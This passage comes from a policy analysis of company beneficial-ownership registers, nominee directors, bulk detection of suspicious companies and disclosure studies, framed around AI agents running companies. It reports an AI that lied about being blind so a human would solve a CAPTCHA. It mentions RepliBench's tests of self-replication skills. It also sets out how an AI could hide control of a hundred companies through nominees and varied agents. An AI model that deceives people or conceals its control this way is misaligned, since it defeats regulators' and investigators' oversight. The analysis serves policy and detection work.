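The experiment has other limits. The researchers recorded what agents asked for by email, not what they would have accepted before forming a company. An agent who answered casually might have demanded a passport later. Agents who never replied are also hard to classify, because silence could mean a refusal, a full inbox or a dead address.

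Even so, the design fits an AI unusually well, because the customers existed only in writing and an AI can write emails like theirs. If an agent never asks for a document, it makes no difference how convincing AI-made passports have become. Britain's new rules should help. A careless British agent can still accept such a customer, but the company cannot form until its director has verified an identity. Most American states have no comparable step.

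### What AI changes about identity checks

Good forgeries can get past document checks. Open Ownership expects generative AI to make false documents "significantly easier" to produce and thinks it might also defeat facial recognition. It advises registrars to follow the work of identity specialists instead of trying to solve the problem alone, and to consider having trusted third parties check documents in person. Knobel, in ACAMS Today, worries most about countries where a founder can form a company and open its bank account without meeting anyone. EU law requires member states to offer online formation for at least private limited companies.

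The reasoning in both pieces is plausible, and convincing fakes have surely become cheaper to make, but neither piece reports a test of how often AI-made documents pass. The checks have also changed, and a service that reads a passport's chip relies much less on how the document looks.

RepliBench, a set of tasks published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in April 2025, provides some evidence on whether AI agents can get through such checks by themselves. It covers tasks that an AI would need to master in order to copy itself and keep running without human help. The models tested could do many of them but struggled with the identity checks that businesses run on new customers. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this result is not a reliable guide to those of late 2026.

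An AI may be able to pass a check with human help. Knobel recalls a test in which an AI hired a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out of websites, and claimed to be a blind person when the human asked. He points out that an AI could likewise hire a nominee to form a company in person, so "at least one human" would be involved. Daniel Marsh's company would then be the same kind of case as Rosa's.

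### The false owner and the willing nominee

The table shows what the three checks would find if each worked perfectly.

| Owner on record | Existence check | Impersonation check | Ownership check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Marsh, invented | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Daniel Marsh, a real man whose details somebody stole | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Rosa | Passes | Passes | Passes, on a literal reading |

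Identity checks help against false owners. According to Spotlight on Corruption, Companies House has removed 73,000 incorporation documents since March 2024 because it suspected them of using people's details without consent. To use Daniel Marsh's name for a new British company, a thief must now impersonate him convincingly instead of just typing his name into a form.

Older companies are harder to check. If "Daniel Marsh" became a director in 2019, his entry stays on the public register even if he has not verified his identity. Companies House plans to mark such entries, but for now the mark would be a weak warning. If 10,000 of the two million overdue appointments belonged to false people (an invented figure), only one marked entry in 200 would be false. Most of the rest would belong to people like the director in Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First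 Prosecutions* (2026), who was real but verified about nine months late, and whom a court fined £166. The warning will become stronger as more real directors verify.

Even a perfect ownership check would probably confirm Rosa's entry. An official would instead have to ask who decides what the company does, and no register requires her to answer that.

The best reply is that a verified nominee is still useful, because investigators can find Rosa, ask who pays her and read her emails, and the law can hold her responsible. *Director, Company Secretary and Nominee Shareholder Services*, guidance for British tax officials, calls some nominees "paper figureheads" but explains that a director's duties fall on whoever the register lists. The Insolvency Service, which investigates company misconduct, has shown it will act on this. Credit Connect's *Four-year ban for director at companies linked to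 fraudulent scheme* reports that one director accepted a four-year ban over a fraudulent scheme, although she said she had no part in creating or running it.

Questioning the person on record can also reveal links between companies. Mondaq's *UK Insolvency Service Continues Crackdown On Firms Exploiting Companies House Register* describes two firms that had registered more than 4,300 British companies for mostly Chinese clients. Their listed director had admitted that the two were essentially one company. Both had been controlled by a man whose name had never appeared on the register. He denied all knowledge of them, but a signed rental agreement connected him with one.

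Other nominees have had little to tell investigators. Findley and colleagues describe Lu Zhang, whom a New Zealand court convicted on 74 counts of giving a false address in connection with companies set up by the GT Group. The court soon released her because she clearly knew of no other crimes, although the GT Group had also formed companies that laundered money for a Mexican drug cartel. Sometimes investigators have nobody useful to question. In September 2026 the Insolvency Service (2026) shut down seven linked companies that had refused to cooperate, and it never discovered who controlled some of them.

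Rosa would know some things that Lu Zhang would not, because she receives instructions. She could hand over an email address, a record of payments and perhaps the fact that her employer replies at four in the morning. If a human is behind the AI, the payments may lead to that person. If not, her evidence might be the first sign that the company has no human in charge, which no register entry would reveal. Punishing her would do less good than using her evidence, because the AI could hire someone else.

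However, the AI would have to pay that person. An invented owner costs almost nothing, while a hundred nominees at Rosa's rate would cost £20,000 a month, and any of them might reveal the arrangement, resign or keep the company for themselves. Identity checks therefore make it more expensive to conceal an AI's control of a company. They also create a human witness, who helps only if an investigator has a reason to contact them.

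## Finding suspicious companies in bulk

An investigator might decide to question Rosa after comparing her company with thousands of others. If one AI runs a hundred companies, they might share an address, a formation agent or a filing date. Anyone who can download a whole register can look for such patterns, although few outsiders in the EU can now download one. But honest businesses produce the same patterns, and they far outnumber those run by AI.

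### Companies made in batches

The British register held 5,479,045 companies at the end of March 2026, according to Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK January to March 2026* (2026). In the previous three months it gained 204,612 new companies, or about 2,270 a day, and lost 190,836 through dissolution.

Formation agents create many of these companies. In 2018 the anti-corruption campaign group Global Witness described a British agent, Duport Associates, whose website offered companies for £14 and claimed that the firm formed around 10,000 a year, or about 27 a day. The register listed the firm's managing director as the beneficial owner of 997 companies. Most were dormant, and Global Witness thought they were probably shelf companies waiting for a buyer. Some of the firm's shelf companies were more than ten years old, and age makes a company look more credible. Agents also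 often let customers use their office as a registered address. The same agent's name or address can therefore appear on thousands of unrelated companies.

Global Witness found that at addresses with more than 100 companies, on average, 3% of the companies said they had no beneficial owner. At a business centre in Leeds, 95% of the 1,157 companies said this. One man was the director of 761 of those. He had two convictions for fraud and tax evasion, partly related to a £10 million smuggling ring. Many of his companies were dormant.

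The statement can be true if four or more people own equal shares. But a dormant company rarely needs that many shareholders, so it seems unlikely that hundreds of these statements were true. Global Witness urged the authorities to investigate but did not establish who owned the companies.

Companies House can now question what companies file. In the year to 3 March 2025 it challenged 100,400 companies, according to Sovereign Group's *Companies House claims new powers are yielding "real-world impact"*. The challenges concerned 82,600 registered offices, 66,900 officers' addresses and 49,800 incorporation documents, among other things. By June 2026 it had removed 151,000 company addresses in a little over two years, according to the UK government's *Progress made in cleaning up Companies House register*. City AM's *Companies House crackdown* reports that a campaign against suspicious formation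 agents and high-risk addresses led to about 11,500 companies being struck off in a year. These figures measure officials' activity and are a poor guide to how many false companies exist.

In the United States, an analyst has to work state by state. *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that California, Delaware, Florida, New York and Texas had nearly 40% of the country's corporations and LLCs in July 2025. All five states collect the name or address of at least one director or officer of a corporation. California, Florida and Texas also collect a member's or manager's details for LLCs. Delaware does not, and neither does New York for LLCs formed in the United States. Only three states and the District of Columbia collect information about shareholders.

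A hundred Delaware LLCs might therefore have nothing in common on the public record except a registered agent, which they would share with many unrelated companies. Since 2019 Delaware has required these agents to take steps to verify their customers' identities, but the state's downloadable records don't include the customers' names.

### Which entries describe one person

Before counting a person's companies, an analyst has to decide which entries refer to that person. In an example from Open Ownership, one company reports its owner as "Miranda A. Evans" and another as "Miranda Evans". The British register publishes an owner's month and year of birth, but Global Witness found that this did not always distinguish people with common names. Owners also often gave different addresses for different companies. The Austrian company register identifies people only by name and address, according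 to *BiRank vs PageRank* (2022), a study that used the register to predict tax risks.

Matching usually takes three steps. Five million entries make about 12.5 trillion possible pairs, so the software first picks out pairs that share something, such as part of a name or a passport number. This is called blocking. The software then scores how likely each remaining pair is to describe the same person. Finally, it groups the matching entries by person.

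Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSanctions Pairs*, tested the scoring step on 755,540 pairs of records from sanctions lists, company registers and similar sources. Human analysts had judged about two-thirds of the pairs, and the rest followed automatically from those judgements. An older rule-based system found 99.4% of the true matches but, judging from its other published scores, also wrongly joined about six in ten of the non-matching pairs. Blocking had already removed the easy cases, so the remaining pairs looked alike. One non-matching pair was two men called Khalid Mehmood on the same Pakistani list of proscribed persons. They had different identity numbers and different fathers, but the system gave the pair a score of 0.98, close to the maximum.

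Language models did much better. The best scored 99.0% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false matches, compared with 91.3% for the rules. The gap is bigger than it looks, because a program that labelled every pair a match would have scored 87%. But Smith and colleagues did not test records from people who deliberately vary their details to avoid a match, as an AI hiding a hundred companies might.

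Errors can also spread when the software groups the entries. If it matches A with B and B with C, the simplest method treats all three as one person, even if A and C are clearly different people. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026) warns that the risk of merging different people grows with the size of the population. It compared eleven grouping methods on three simulated datasets and one real one, and the best made up to 66% fewer errors than the simplest. In a register of five million companies, a better method could help distinguish one person who owns a hundred companies from several people who share a name.

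### Turning a register into a graph

Once the analyst has identified the people and companies in the register, they can turn it into a graph, where people, companies and addresses are points and lines show relationships such as "is a director of" or "has its office at". The system in *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) always puts an event, such as a published resolution, between a person and a company instead of linking them directly, so the graph also preserves the order of events.

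Analysts then look for unusual shapes:

- A hub is a person or address with far more lines than usual.
- A loop is a line of control that leads from a company back to itself.
- A burst is a large number of related companies formed within a short time.
- An unusual chain has more layers of ownership than the business seems to need, or runs through countries that keep owners secret.

Spotting unusual directors or bursts of new companies requires knowing what is normal. *Who Sits Where?* (2026) mapped 54,216 directors of Indian companies and found that 41% held one directorship and 17% held two, so a director of a hundred companies would stand out. The average was more than five, but a random sample would probably have a lower average, because the paper's network was built outwards from one starting point and reached the heads of several conglomerates. A hundred companies formed in Britain on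 the same day would be only about 4% of that day's total, so nobody would notice them unless they also shared an address or an agent.

Analysts can also look for connected components, which are groups of points linked to one another, directly or indirectly, but not to the rest of the graph. Nicolás-Carlock and Luna-Pla (2023), in *Organized crime behavior of shell-company networks in procurement*, applied this to two documented corruption cases in Mexico, using ownership and management records to find groups among companies that had been selling to the government as separate suppliers. The method works only if the companies share an owner or manager, which a careful organiser could avoid.

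### The British register in 2018

Global Witness and volunteers from the charity DataKind UK carried out the best-known early search of a whole register. They took the British ownership data as it stood on 1 March 2018 and combined it with other information, such as lists of politicians and of company officers. In all they analysed more than 10 million records. They found that:

- about 335,000 companies, or roughly 8% of those covered, said they had no beneficial owner
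- more than 9,000 companies had an owner who controlled over 100 companies
- 328 companies belonged to loops of control
- more than 208,000 companies had their registered office at a "company factory", an address that large numbers of companies share

Only 31 owners controlled more than 100 companies each, while more than 800 directors ran that many, so controlling that many companies was a more distinctive sign in an owner than in a director. Global Witness also counted each company's red flags, such as a link to a company suspected of money laundering, and found 2,682 companies with at least three.

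It supported the flags with individual cases but did not measure how often the flags were right, and it stressed that a flag did not in itself indicate wrongdoing. In one of its cases, a company part-owned by Jeremy Hunt, then a cabinet minister, had said it had no beneficial owner, although he and his wife each held more than 25%. His spokesman said that his accountant had made a mistake, and the wrong entry did not mean that the company was a front for anyone.

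The 335,000 statements also make it hard to find a British shop owned by a memberless company, because the shop would file the same statement.

### Testing flags against known cases

Later researchers have checked their flags against evidence from outside the register. A Dutch study comes closest to the problem of the hundred companies. Some firms in the Netherlands manage companies for clients under licence, and *Uncovering the Size of the Illegal Corporate Service Provider Industry* (2021) looked for people who did so illegally. The researchers described the network around each of 36,543 directors with at least three positions, including the director's companies and those companies' addresses, owners and other directors. They then searched for directors whose networks resembled those of 909 licensed providers.

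This flagged 3,830 directors, whom the researchers checked by hand. The later journal version, *Uncovering the size of the illegal corporate service provider industry*, reports that 886 were licensed providers, 330 were illegal providers, 2,056 were not providers and 558 remained unclear. About 11% of the flagged directors without a licence were therefore illegal providers. A second method, logistic regression, flagged another 3,691 unlicensed directors, of whom only 61, or less than 2%, were illegal providers.

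*Financial crime risk assessment* (Jofre, Bosisio and Riccardi, 2024) examined the ownership structures of 2.6 million companies in eight European countries and found that companies with complex structures and owners from high-risk countries were more likely to be involved in crime. An earlier draft, *Money laundering and the detection of bad companies* (Jofre, Bosisio and colleagues, 2021), covered about 3 million companies in nine countries and explains the checks in more detail. The researchers compared their risk indicators with lists of companies and owners that had faced sanctions or enforcement. The models detected 81% of the companies under sanctions and 70% of those that had faced enforcement. These rates do not show how many other companies the models would flag by mistake, and they depend on cases that the authorities had already found. Rosa's company has a single owner and no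 foreign links, so it should score low on every indicator.

Italy's financial intelligence unit uses a wider range of data. Cariello, De Simoni and Iezzi (2024), in *A machine learning approach for the detection of firms*, trained a model to identify companies linked to organised crime, using balance sheets, bank debts and employment figures as well as details of owners and directors. Of the 28,570 examples of linked companies, a few hundred had been seized by the authorities, but most were included because their owners or managers had come up in investigations of organised crime, which is weaker evidence. On companies not used in training, the model correctly identified 76% of the linked companies and 74% of the presumably lawful ones, so it flagged about a quarter of the lawful companies. Cariello and colleagues suggest using the score for preliminary screening, and using it for more than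 that would clearly be unsafe.

Other software tries to name the hidden owner. Bingham (2026), in *When Concealed Links Cannot Be Recovered*, tested this on a graph of 814,344 offshore entities from the Panama Papers and other leaks. Bingham removed the 84,172 links between owners and their companies, then tried to recover them from the rest of the graph. In each trial, the software had to tell the true owner from a decoy. In about a fifth of cases, the owner had no other link in the graph, and every method scored exactly 0.5 on these, the same as chance.

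If two possible owners of company e, o and o′, could swap places without changing the graph, any score s that depends only on the graph must give both the same result, s(o, e) = s(o′, e). If k candidates are interchangeable in this way, the chance of ranking the true owner first is at most 1/k. A more powerful model would do no better, because the graph does not contain the information needed to tell them apart. Owners with more than 40 other links were much easier to find, with a score of 0.955.

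Bingham also shows how easily a test can overstate how well the software works. When the decoys were people with a visible link to the company, the score for one task rose from 0.577 to 0.989, because the software had only learned to pick the candidate without a link.

An AI in control of a company would be harder to find than Bingham's hidden owners, because it would not appear in the graph as they did. The agents who set up such companies are more visible. In the leaked data, the top 1% of agents accounted for 62.7% of the links between agents and the companies they formed.

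### When almost every flag is wrong

Even a very good test will mostly produce false alarms if it looks for something rare. Suppose a register has 5 million companies, of which 500 are under AI control, and a test finds 90% of those 500 and wrongly flags only 1% of the other companies. These figures are invented, and nobody has such a test.

| | AI-controlled | Other companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
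| Flagged | 450 | 49,995 | 50,445 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 4,949,505 | 4,949,555 |
| Total | 500 | 4,999,500 | 5,000,000 |

Only 450 of the 50,445 flags are correct, or about 0.9%. One official spending an hour on each flagged company would need about 30 years to check them all. For half the flags to be correct, the test would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 11,000 ordinary companies.

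A second test would help if it made different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would still flag 405 of the 450 AI-controlled companies and about 500 of the others, so about 45% of the remaining flags would be correct. Real tests are unlikely to be so independent. One test might flag a formation agent's shelf companies because they share an address, and another might flag them for sharing a filing date.

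Officials could save more work by looking for groups of companies. If the 500 companies were in five groups of 100, an official who exposed one company might find the other 99 in its group through it. The official could also rule out a thousand shelf companies with one call to the agent who set them up.

### A hundred companies run by one AI

Suppose an AI formed its hundred phone-case companies in one week through one British agent. They would probably share a registered office and have similar formation dates. They might also describe their business identically, use the same standard articles and later file similarly worded accounts. Companies House might be able to see non-public details, such as whether the same card paid the fees.

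Customers of an ordinary agent leave most of these traces too. *Uncovering the size of the illegal corporate service provider industry*, the journal version of the Dutch study, includes a picture of a suspected illegal provider, with one director and one address connected to many companies with different owners. The picture would look much the same if an AI directed the companies through a nominee. So would a licensed provider's, since the researchers used licensed providers as their model. Similar wording will become a weaker clue as more honest owners use AI to write their filings.

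The AI could avoid most of these traces by using different agents and addresses and spreading the filings over a year. This would cost more but take little effort for software. If the AI also hired a different nominee for each company, accurate record matching would show a hundred different people. The AI would be much easier to find if it used Daniel Marsh's stolen details for every company, because few people on the register appear to own that many.

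Even if an analyst connected all hundred companies, the graph would not show whether the link was an AI, a fraudster or a busy accountant. Registers have no field for who makes a company's decisions, so the analyst would have to find that out from other sources.

The missing field also makes it hard to build a better test. Open Ownership suggests that registrars could train software on filings that staff have already flagged, along with the reviewers' verdicts. The Italian researchers had thousands of companies with suspected links to organised crime, but nobody has a comparable list of companies known to be under AI control. None of the studies described here tried to detect AI control, and nobody appears to have published one that did. A list might begin with companies like Manfred's, whose makers advertise what they have done, but software trained on those could easily miss a company whose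 AI was trying to look like Amir.

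## Whether ownership disclosure changes behaviour

A register may reduce hidden ownership even if no analyst searches it. A corrupt official who expects the register to name him as the owner of a London house may decide not to buy it. Researchers have looked for this effect mostly in property markets, where sales leave a public record, and their findings conflict.

### Four responses to a disclosure rule

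Suppose a new law requires Nora to name herself as the owner of the shoe shop Brightstep. It could have four effects:

- **Deterrence.** Nora closes the company, or never forms it, because she does not want anyone to see her name.
- **Displacement.** She moves the business to a country or legal form that the law does not cover.
- **Detection.** She stays, and an investigator uses her entry to find out something she had hidden.
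- **Compliance on paper.** The company files on time, but the entry names Paul, her nominee, and nothing else changes.

Deterrence and displacement are easy to confuse because both reduce the number of companies in the country that passed the law. Displacement can be large. *The End of Londongrad* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2025) cites an estimate that up to $45 billion went into British property through offshore companies between 2013 and 2016. At the time, countries had agreed to share information about foreigners' bank accounts but not about their houses.

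If fewer people use companies once they must disclose ownership, some of those who stopped may have had nothing criminal to hide. *Anonymous Capital Flows and US Housing Markets* (Hundtofte and Rantala, 2018) lists tax evasion and money laundering among the reasons for buying an American home through a company, but also lists sharing ownership, limiting liability and a preference for privacy.

### Scottish limited partnerships

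Britain extended its ownership disclosure rules to Scottish limited partnerships in June 2017. These partnerships had appeared in several money-laundering scandals. Unlike an English limited partnership, a Scottish one is a legal person and can own property in its own name. In 2018 Global Witness reported that new registrations had fallen about 80% from their peak.

The 80% fall is measured from a peak at the end of 2015, a year and a half before the duty began, so it includes any decline that came earlier. Bad publicity may also have put off customers and banks. The figure has no comparison group, and limited partnerships in England and Northern Ireland did not have to report their owners, so some founders may have registered there instead. The fall is good evidence that people stopped forming Scottish partnerships, but much weaker evidence that they stopped hiding their ownership.

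### The American orders on house purchases

American mortgage lenders have to check who is behind a company that borrows from them, so companies that bought houses without a loan used to avoid this check. In 2016 FinCEN began to close this gap with temporary Geographic Targeting Orders. According to ProMarket (2018), the orders made title insurers, which insure buyers against defects in the seller's ownership, identify the people behind certain shell companies. The first orders covered homes bought without a loan for $1 million or more in Miami-Dade and $3 million or more in New York. FinCEN later extended them to 22 counties and lowered the threshold to $300,000. It shared the names with law enforcement but did not publish them.

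Hundtofte and Rantala used a database from the property website Zillow to track the weekly value of cash purchases by companies, and found a large, sudden fall when the first FinCEN orders began. They estimated that weekly purchases in an average local market fell by about $652,000 in one version of the analysis and $402,000 in another, although the second estimate was only weakly significant. In a paper on the same data, they put the overall fall in these purchases at about 70%. Buyers did not seem to move to counties outside the orders, perhaps because they feared that FinCEN would secretly extend the orders there. Individuals bought slightly more homes for cash in their own names.

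Later research found almost no effect. *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2022) used the same database, with data up to 2019, to compare 18 counties under the orders with counties that had no order yet. On average, cash purchases by companies fell by about 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 12%. This range is consistent with a modest effect but not with a fall of 70%.

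As a control, Collin and colleagues also counted homes that individuals bought with mortgages, which the orders should not have affected. These purchases fell about as much as company cash purchases. In Miami and Manhattan, both kinds of purchase fell after the first order. When the researchers repeated the main analysis with different samples and methods, only four of the 144 versions gave a statistically significant result.

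They found little sign of displacement either. Purchases through trusts, which the orders did not cover, did not increase, and sale prices did not cluster just below the reporting thresholds. In the same data, prices in New York City did cluster just below $1 million, where a 1% "mansion tax" begins. The method can therefore detect people avoiding a threshold, and buyers apparently cared more about the tax than about giving their names to FinCEN.

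The clustering test would also work for the 25% ownership threshold. If owners were splitting their shares to avoid disclosure, holdings of 24% should be unusually common. Knobel suspects that some companies do this, and counting these holdings would show how many. The data could come from the shareholder lists that British companies file, but not from a beneficial ownership register, which leaves out everyone below the threshold.

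### Why the American results conflict

Hundtofte and Rantala identified corporate buyers using a field in Zillow's data that describes the type of buyer. Collin and colleagues instead searched the buyers' names for words such as "LLC". They think the 70% fall came from misidentified buyers.

Suppose companies buy 100 homes a week all year, but from March the database labels only 30 a week as bought by companies. Corporate purchases would seem to fall by 70% even though the market had not changed. A study that looks for a sudden break at one date is especially vulnerable to this error. Hundtofte and Rantala list a check against another firm's property records, but those records were for 2015, before the orders began.

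Name searches can also produce mistakes, but these are unlikely to become much more common in the same month as a new order. The later study also covers more years and tests whether unaffected purchases fell too, so its result is more believable.

### Offshore owners of British property

British ministers had promised since 2016 to make foreign companies that own land name their beneficial owners. They did little until Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Parliament then passed the law within weeks, and the Register of Overseas Entities opened to the public on 1 August. A foreign company must now register before it can get legal title to land it buys. Foreign companies that already owned land had until 31 January 2023 to register.

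In their 2025 study, Collin and colleagues compared companies from 53 tax havens, where owners had most secrecy to lose, with companies from other foreign jurisdictions. If H is the average number of properties that companies from one haven buy in a month, and N is the same average for one of the other jurisdictions, the estimate is:

effect = (H after − H before) − (N after − N before)

Subtracting the change in N removes anything that affected all foreign buyers equally, such as higher interest rates.

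After February 2022, companies from each haven bought about 3.6 fewer properties a month than expected from the comparison, worth about £4.8 million. Across all 53 havens, this comes to £255 million a month, equivalent to about a fifth of the roughly £1.2 billion a month that overseas companies had been spending before the law.

The estimate of £255 million a month depends heavily on five large havens: Guernsey, Jersey, the Isle of Man, Luxembourg and the British Virgin Islands. Without them, it drops to about £25 million. The direction of the result is more certain than its size, because the chance that a haven's companies bought anything in a given month fell by 5.7 percentage points, and by slightly more without those five.

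The invasion could also explain the fall, since sanctions and a weak rouble would have kept Russians away even without a register. Collin and colleagues tested this by removing the havens most popular with Russians from the analysis, one after another. On most measures the fall remained significant until they had removed 10 to 13 havens. They had also published their analysis plan before examining the post-invasion data, which makes it less likely that they chose a method to suit the result.

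Some of the measured effect may come from buyers switching jurisdictions. Suppose companies from havens and from other jurisdictions each buy 100 properties a month, and ten buyers switch from a haven to another jurisdiction. The formula gives (90 − 100) − (110 − 100) = −20, although nobody has stopped buying. Such switching cannot explain the whole result, because the overseas share of all corporate purchases by value also fell, from around 20% to around 10%.

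Buyers might instead have used British shell companies. The researchers checked whether suspicious British companies bought more property in areas that offshore buyers had favoured, and found no consistent increase. However, their broadest measure of suspicion showed about 1.4 extra transactions a month in each of these areas, so a little switching seems possible. The data leave out homes held by individuals, such as a house a buyer put in a cousin's name, and would also miss buyers who switched to places like Dubai.

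Existing owners mostly kept their properties. The number held through havens fell only from about 179,000 to 173,000 by the end of 2023.

### Owners missing from the British register

Many owners who kept their property also stayed hidden. Arun Advani and three co-authors estimated in *Catch me if you can* (2023) that essential ownership information was missing or closed to the public for 71% of properties held through overseas companies. Tax Policy Associates' *Who secretly owns Britain* (2026) puts the hidden share at 44%, or about £190 billion of property out of £460 billion. LSE's *Offshore Structuring Briefing 2026* reports that a named owner could be found for 52% of the properties it analysed. These studies count differently, so their figures do not show that the register improved between 2023 and 2026.

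Tax Policy Associates thinks that some of the gaps are accidental but a significant proportion are intentional, and that some owners do not register. Others can stay hidden from the public after filing, and some of their companies have complied fully with the law. According to Collin and colleagues, a company could deny having any qualifying beneficial owner, report nominees from a professional firm, or divide its ownership into stakes below 25%. The law also let companies owned by trusts give the details of the people behind the trust to the tax authority without making them public. Transparency International UK notes that where a trust owns land directly, a reader will probably see only the trustee's name.

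Holdings fell less in havens with more companies of this kind. Collin and colleagues infer that owners who could stay hidden had less reason to sell. That is plausible, but these havens may also attract people who intend to keep their property for decades.

Knobel blames poor compliance mainly on a lack of incentives. A shareholder can vote, collect dividends and control a company without appearing in a beneficial ownership register. A director wants to be in the ordinary company register, because outsiders look there to see who can sign for the company. The British property results fit this argument fairly well. New buyers needed to register to get title, and new purchases fell. Existing owners already had title and mostly kept their property, though they risked fines, prison and being unable to sell. But the same pattern could arise because selling a house takes more effort than not buying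 one.

### Why Britain saw an effect and America did not

Collin and colleagues believe the British law worked because its register is public. Journalists, neighbours and rivals can search it, whereas the names collected in America went to FinCEN. But the two policies also differed in other ways.

| | American orders from 2016 | British register from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to name an owner | Companies buying homes without a loan, in certain counties and above a set price | Overseas companies owning land anywhere in the country |
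| Who could read the names | FinCEN and law enforcement | Anyone, with some exceptions |
| Who checked the names | No clear procedure | A regulated third party, for identity only |
| What happened without a filing | Vague penalties for title insurers | No legal title for the buyer, and possible fines or prison |

The British law also took effect during a war, when newspapers were reporting heavily on oligarchs' houses. Two studies cannot show which of these many differences mattered. Publicity may have deterred buyers, but so may the risk of paying for a house and not getting title to it.

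FinCEN rarely checked compliance with the American orders, so a buyer who gave a false name had little reason to expect trouble. By 2020 it had examined only one of the 29 title insurance companies involved, three years after the first order. Collin and colleagues calculate that the insurers reported at most about nine in ten of the purchases they should have.

The Corporate Transparency Act could have provided a better test. The duty to report owners began in January 2024 and ended for American companies in March 2025. If the duty deterred people who wanted anonymity, company formation should have dipped and then recovered. A comparison group is hard to find because the duty applied in every state at once, but a researcher could compare states that had offered a lot of secrecy with states that had offered less, as the British study did with havens. Conflicting court orders around the turn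 of 2025 would also make the result harder to interpret, since founders may not have known from week to week whether they had to file.

### What investigators did with the names

The American orders may have helped investigators even if they deterred nobody. By August 2019 title insurers had sent FinCEN 23,659 reports, and 37% of them involved someone who had already appeared in a bank's suspicious activity report. Banks often file such reports to protect themselves, so the overlap is weak evidence of crime. More usefully, the FBI linked nearly 7% of the title insurers' reports to people or entities in its ongoing cases.

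Six law enforcement agencies and two task forces told the GAO that they had used the reports. But FinCEN took more than two years to start sharing them systematically, and by 2020 officials knew of no property seized because of a report. Collin and colleagues also found no public criminal case that cited one. This may partly explain the lack of deterrence, since buyers had not seen anyone lose a house because of the reports.

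Detection matters more if an AI runs the company, because it works even if nobody is afraid of being caught. But a report would lead investigators only to the person it named. If Rosa had acted as a front for her AI to buy a house in Miami, the report to FinCEN would have named Rosa.

### An AI that does not fear prison

The buyers in these studies were people, or companies that people controlled. In ACAMS Today, Knobel argues that deterrence theory does not apply to AI. The theory assumes that people avoid crime because they might be caught and punished harshly. No human criminal wants to go to jail, he says, but an AI agent selling drugs online might be unaffected by any sanction. The agent could also form hundreds of limited liability companies, and there might be no human director whom a court could order to pay the companies' debts.

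The argument does not depend on whether an AI has feelings. Suppose a person or an AI is deciding whether to run a hidden company. The expected monthly cost of getting caught is:

cost = p × (M + R + J)

Here p is the chance of getting caught that month, M is the money the company would lose, and R is the cost of starting again with another company. J is the harm to an individual, such as prison and disgrace, converted into pounds. Disclosure is meant to raise p. A public register may also raise J for someone who has committed no crime but would find the publicity embarrassing.

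In an invented example, a company makes £1,000 a month, p is 5%, M is £500 and R is £100. If J is £50,000 for a human owner, the expected cost is £2,530, and the owner would do better to stop. J is zero for an AI, so its expected cost is £30. Even if a register doubled the chance of getting caught, that cost would rise only to £60, and the AI would still profit from continuing.

The same sum shows that Knobel goes too far when he suggests that no sanction would matter. An AI trying to make money has a reason to avoid fines and frozen accounts, because they leave it with less. But both M and R can be small, because the AI can move profits out of the company each week and a new company may cost very little. A rule that made companies expensive to replace would affect an AI's decision even though the threat of prison would not.

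An actual AI might not reason like this. One trained to obey the law might file truthfully without any threat of punishment, and another might pursue its goal without considering penalties at all. In both cases, evidence about property buyers would be a poor guide to the AI's behaviour.

### The people an AI depends on

An AI that runs a company usually needs people, and they can be deterred. Knobel partly accepts this when he observes that "regulated professionals have something to lose". The reply to his argument is therefore that disclosure could deter nominees, operators and bankers instead of the AI. How well it would work depends on what each of them stands to lose.

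Rosa has less to fear from disclosure than an ordinary nominee because, on a literal reading of the rules, her entry is true and she commits no offence by filing it. She might still worry that the police would come to her if the company cheated its customers, and could resign or ask for £500 a month instead of £200, which would raise the cost of starting again. But some people will always lend their names for money, especially if they do not understand the risk.

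The AI's operator has customers and a reputation to protect, but a register does not normally name the operator. Disclosure would put pressure on the operator only if investigators traced Rosa's emails or payments to it.

Banks may be the most useful professionals, because they answer to supervisors and can close the company's account. But professionals are careful only if somebody checks their work. American title insurers also had businesses to lose, but they failed to file some reports when FinCEN examined almost none of the insurers. Formation agents in the *Global Shell Games* experiment became less careful when a customer offered to pay extra.

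Disclosure could probably change behaviour most before the AI takes over the company. The founder of a memberless company has to set up the arrangement, and may not want a permanent public record of having done so. Disclosure would not deter Amir, who has nothing to hide, or someone who asked an AI to make money and never learned that it had formed a company.

Displacement may be a bigger problem with AI than the property studies suggest. An investor moving from a British Virgin Islands company to another arrangement has to find a lawyer, learn new rules and pay fees. Many will not bother, which could be one reason researchers found so little switching. Software could compare the disclosure rules of fifty jurisdictions in an afternoon and apply to register a company in the most lenient one.

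The British rule on legal title would be harder to avoid, and it does not rely on fear. If an AI wanted its overseas company to buy a warehouse in Leeds, the company would have to register first, just as an oligarch's would. But the AI could meet the requirement by giving Rosa's name.

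## Proposals to keep a responsible human behind every company

Rosa can satisfy any rule that requires only a human name. Some reformers therefore want a human to be financially or legally responsible for what each company does. Others would let AI run companies openly, as long as somebody owns them and puts up capital.

### Counting the people who benefit

The Tax Justice Network would test for benefit as well as ownership and control, as Colombia has done, to catch people such as a founder who has given up his shares but still draws an income. Its test covers any human who benefits "in some way". A passport would not show that someone benefits from a company, so registers might also have to collect details of the company's assets, bank accounts, dividends and other payments.

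Registering everyone who benefits from a company "in some way" would include too many people. A company that sells phone cases benefits its landlord, lender and freelance designer, and listing them all would make it hard to spot the person taking the profits. A legislature could count only payments that depend on profits or are made for nothing in return. That would exclude the landlord and include the founder, although the founder could disguise his income as a consultancy fee. The test would work well for someone who asked an AI to make money but owns no part of the company it set up, because that person would count as soon as they received the money.

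### A human at the counter

In ACAMS Today, Knobel proposes that every company should have at least one human who is involved in and liable for it. The authorities would check this when the company forms and whenever its ownership changes, since an AI could otherwise buy a shelf company. Countries could require the person to be a resident, or have a licensed professional confirm that the person exists. The rule would also deal with companies that own each other and have no human above them. Knobel would apply the same principle to running any business, including one that sells through an online platform, until countries find a way to make AI agents obey the law.

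He would also suspend remote company formation, because AI can now produce convincing video. Founders would have to appear in person at a police station, a bank or another official office. The EU's rule on online formation would prevent a member state from requiring this on its own for private limited companies.

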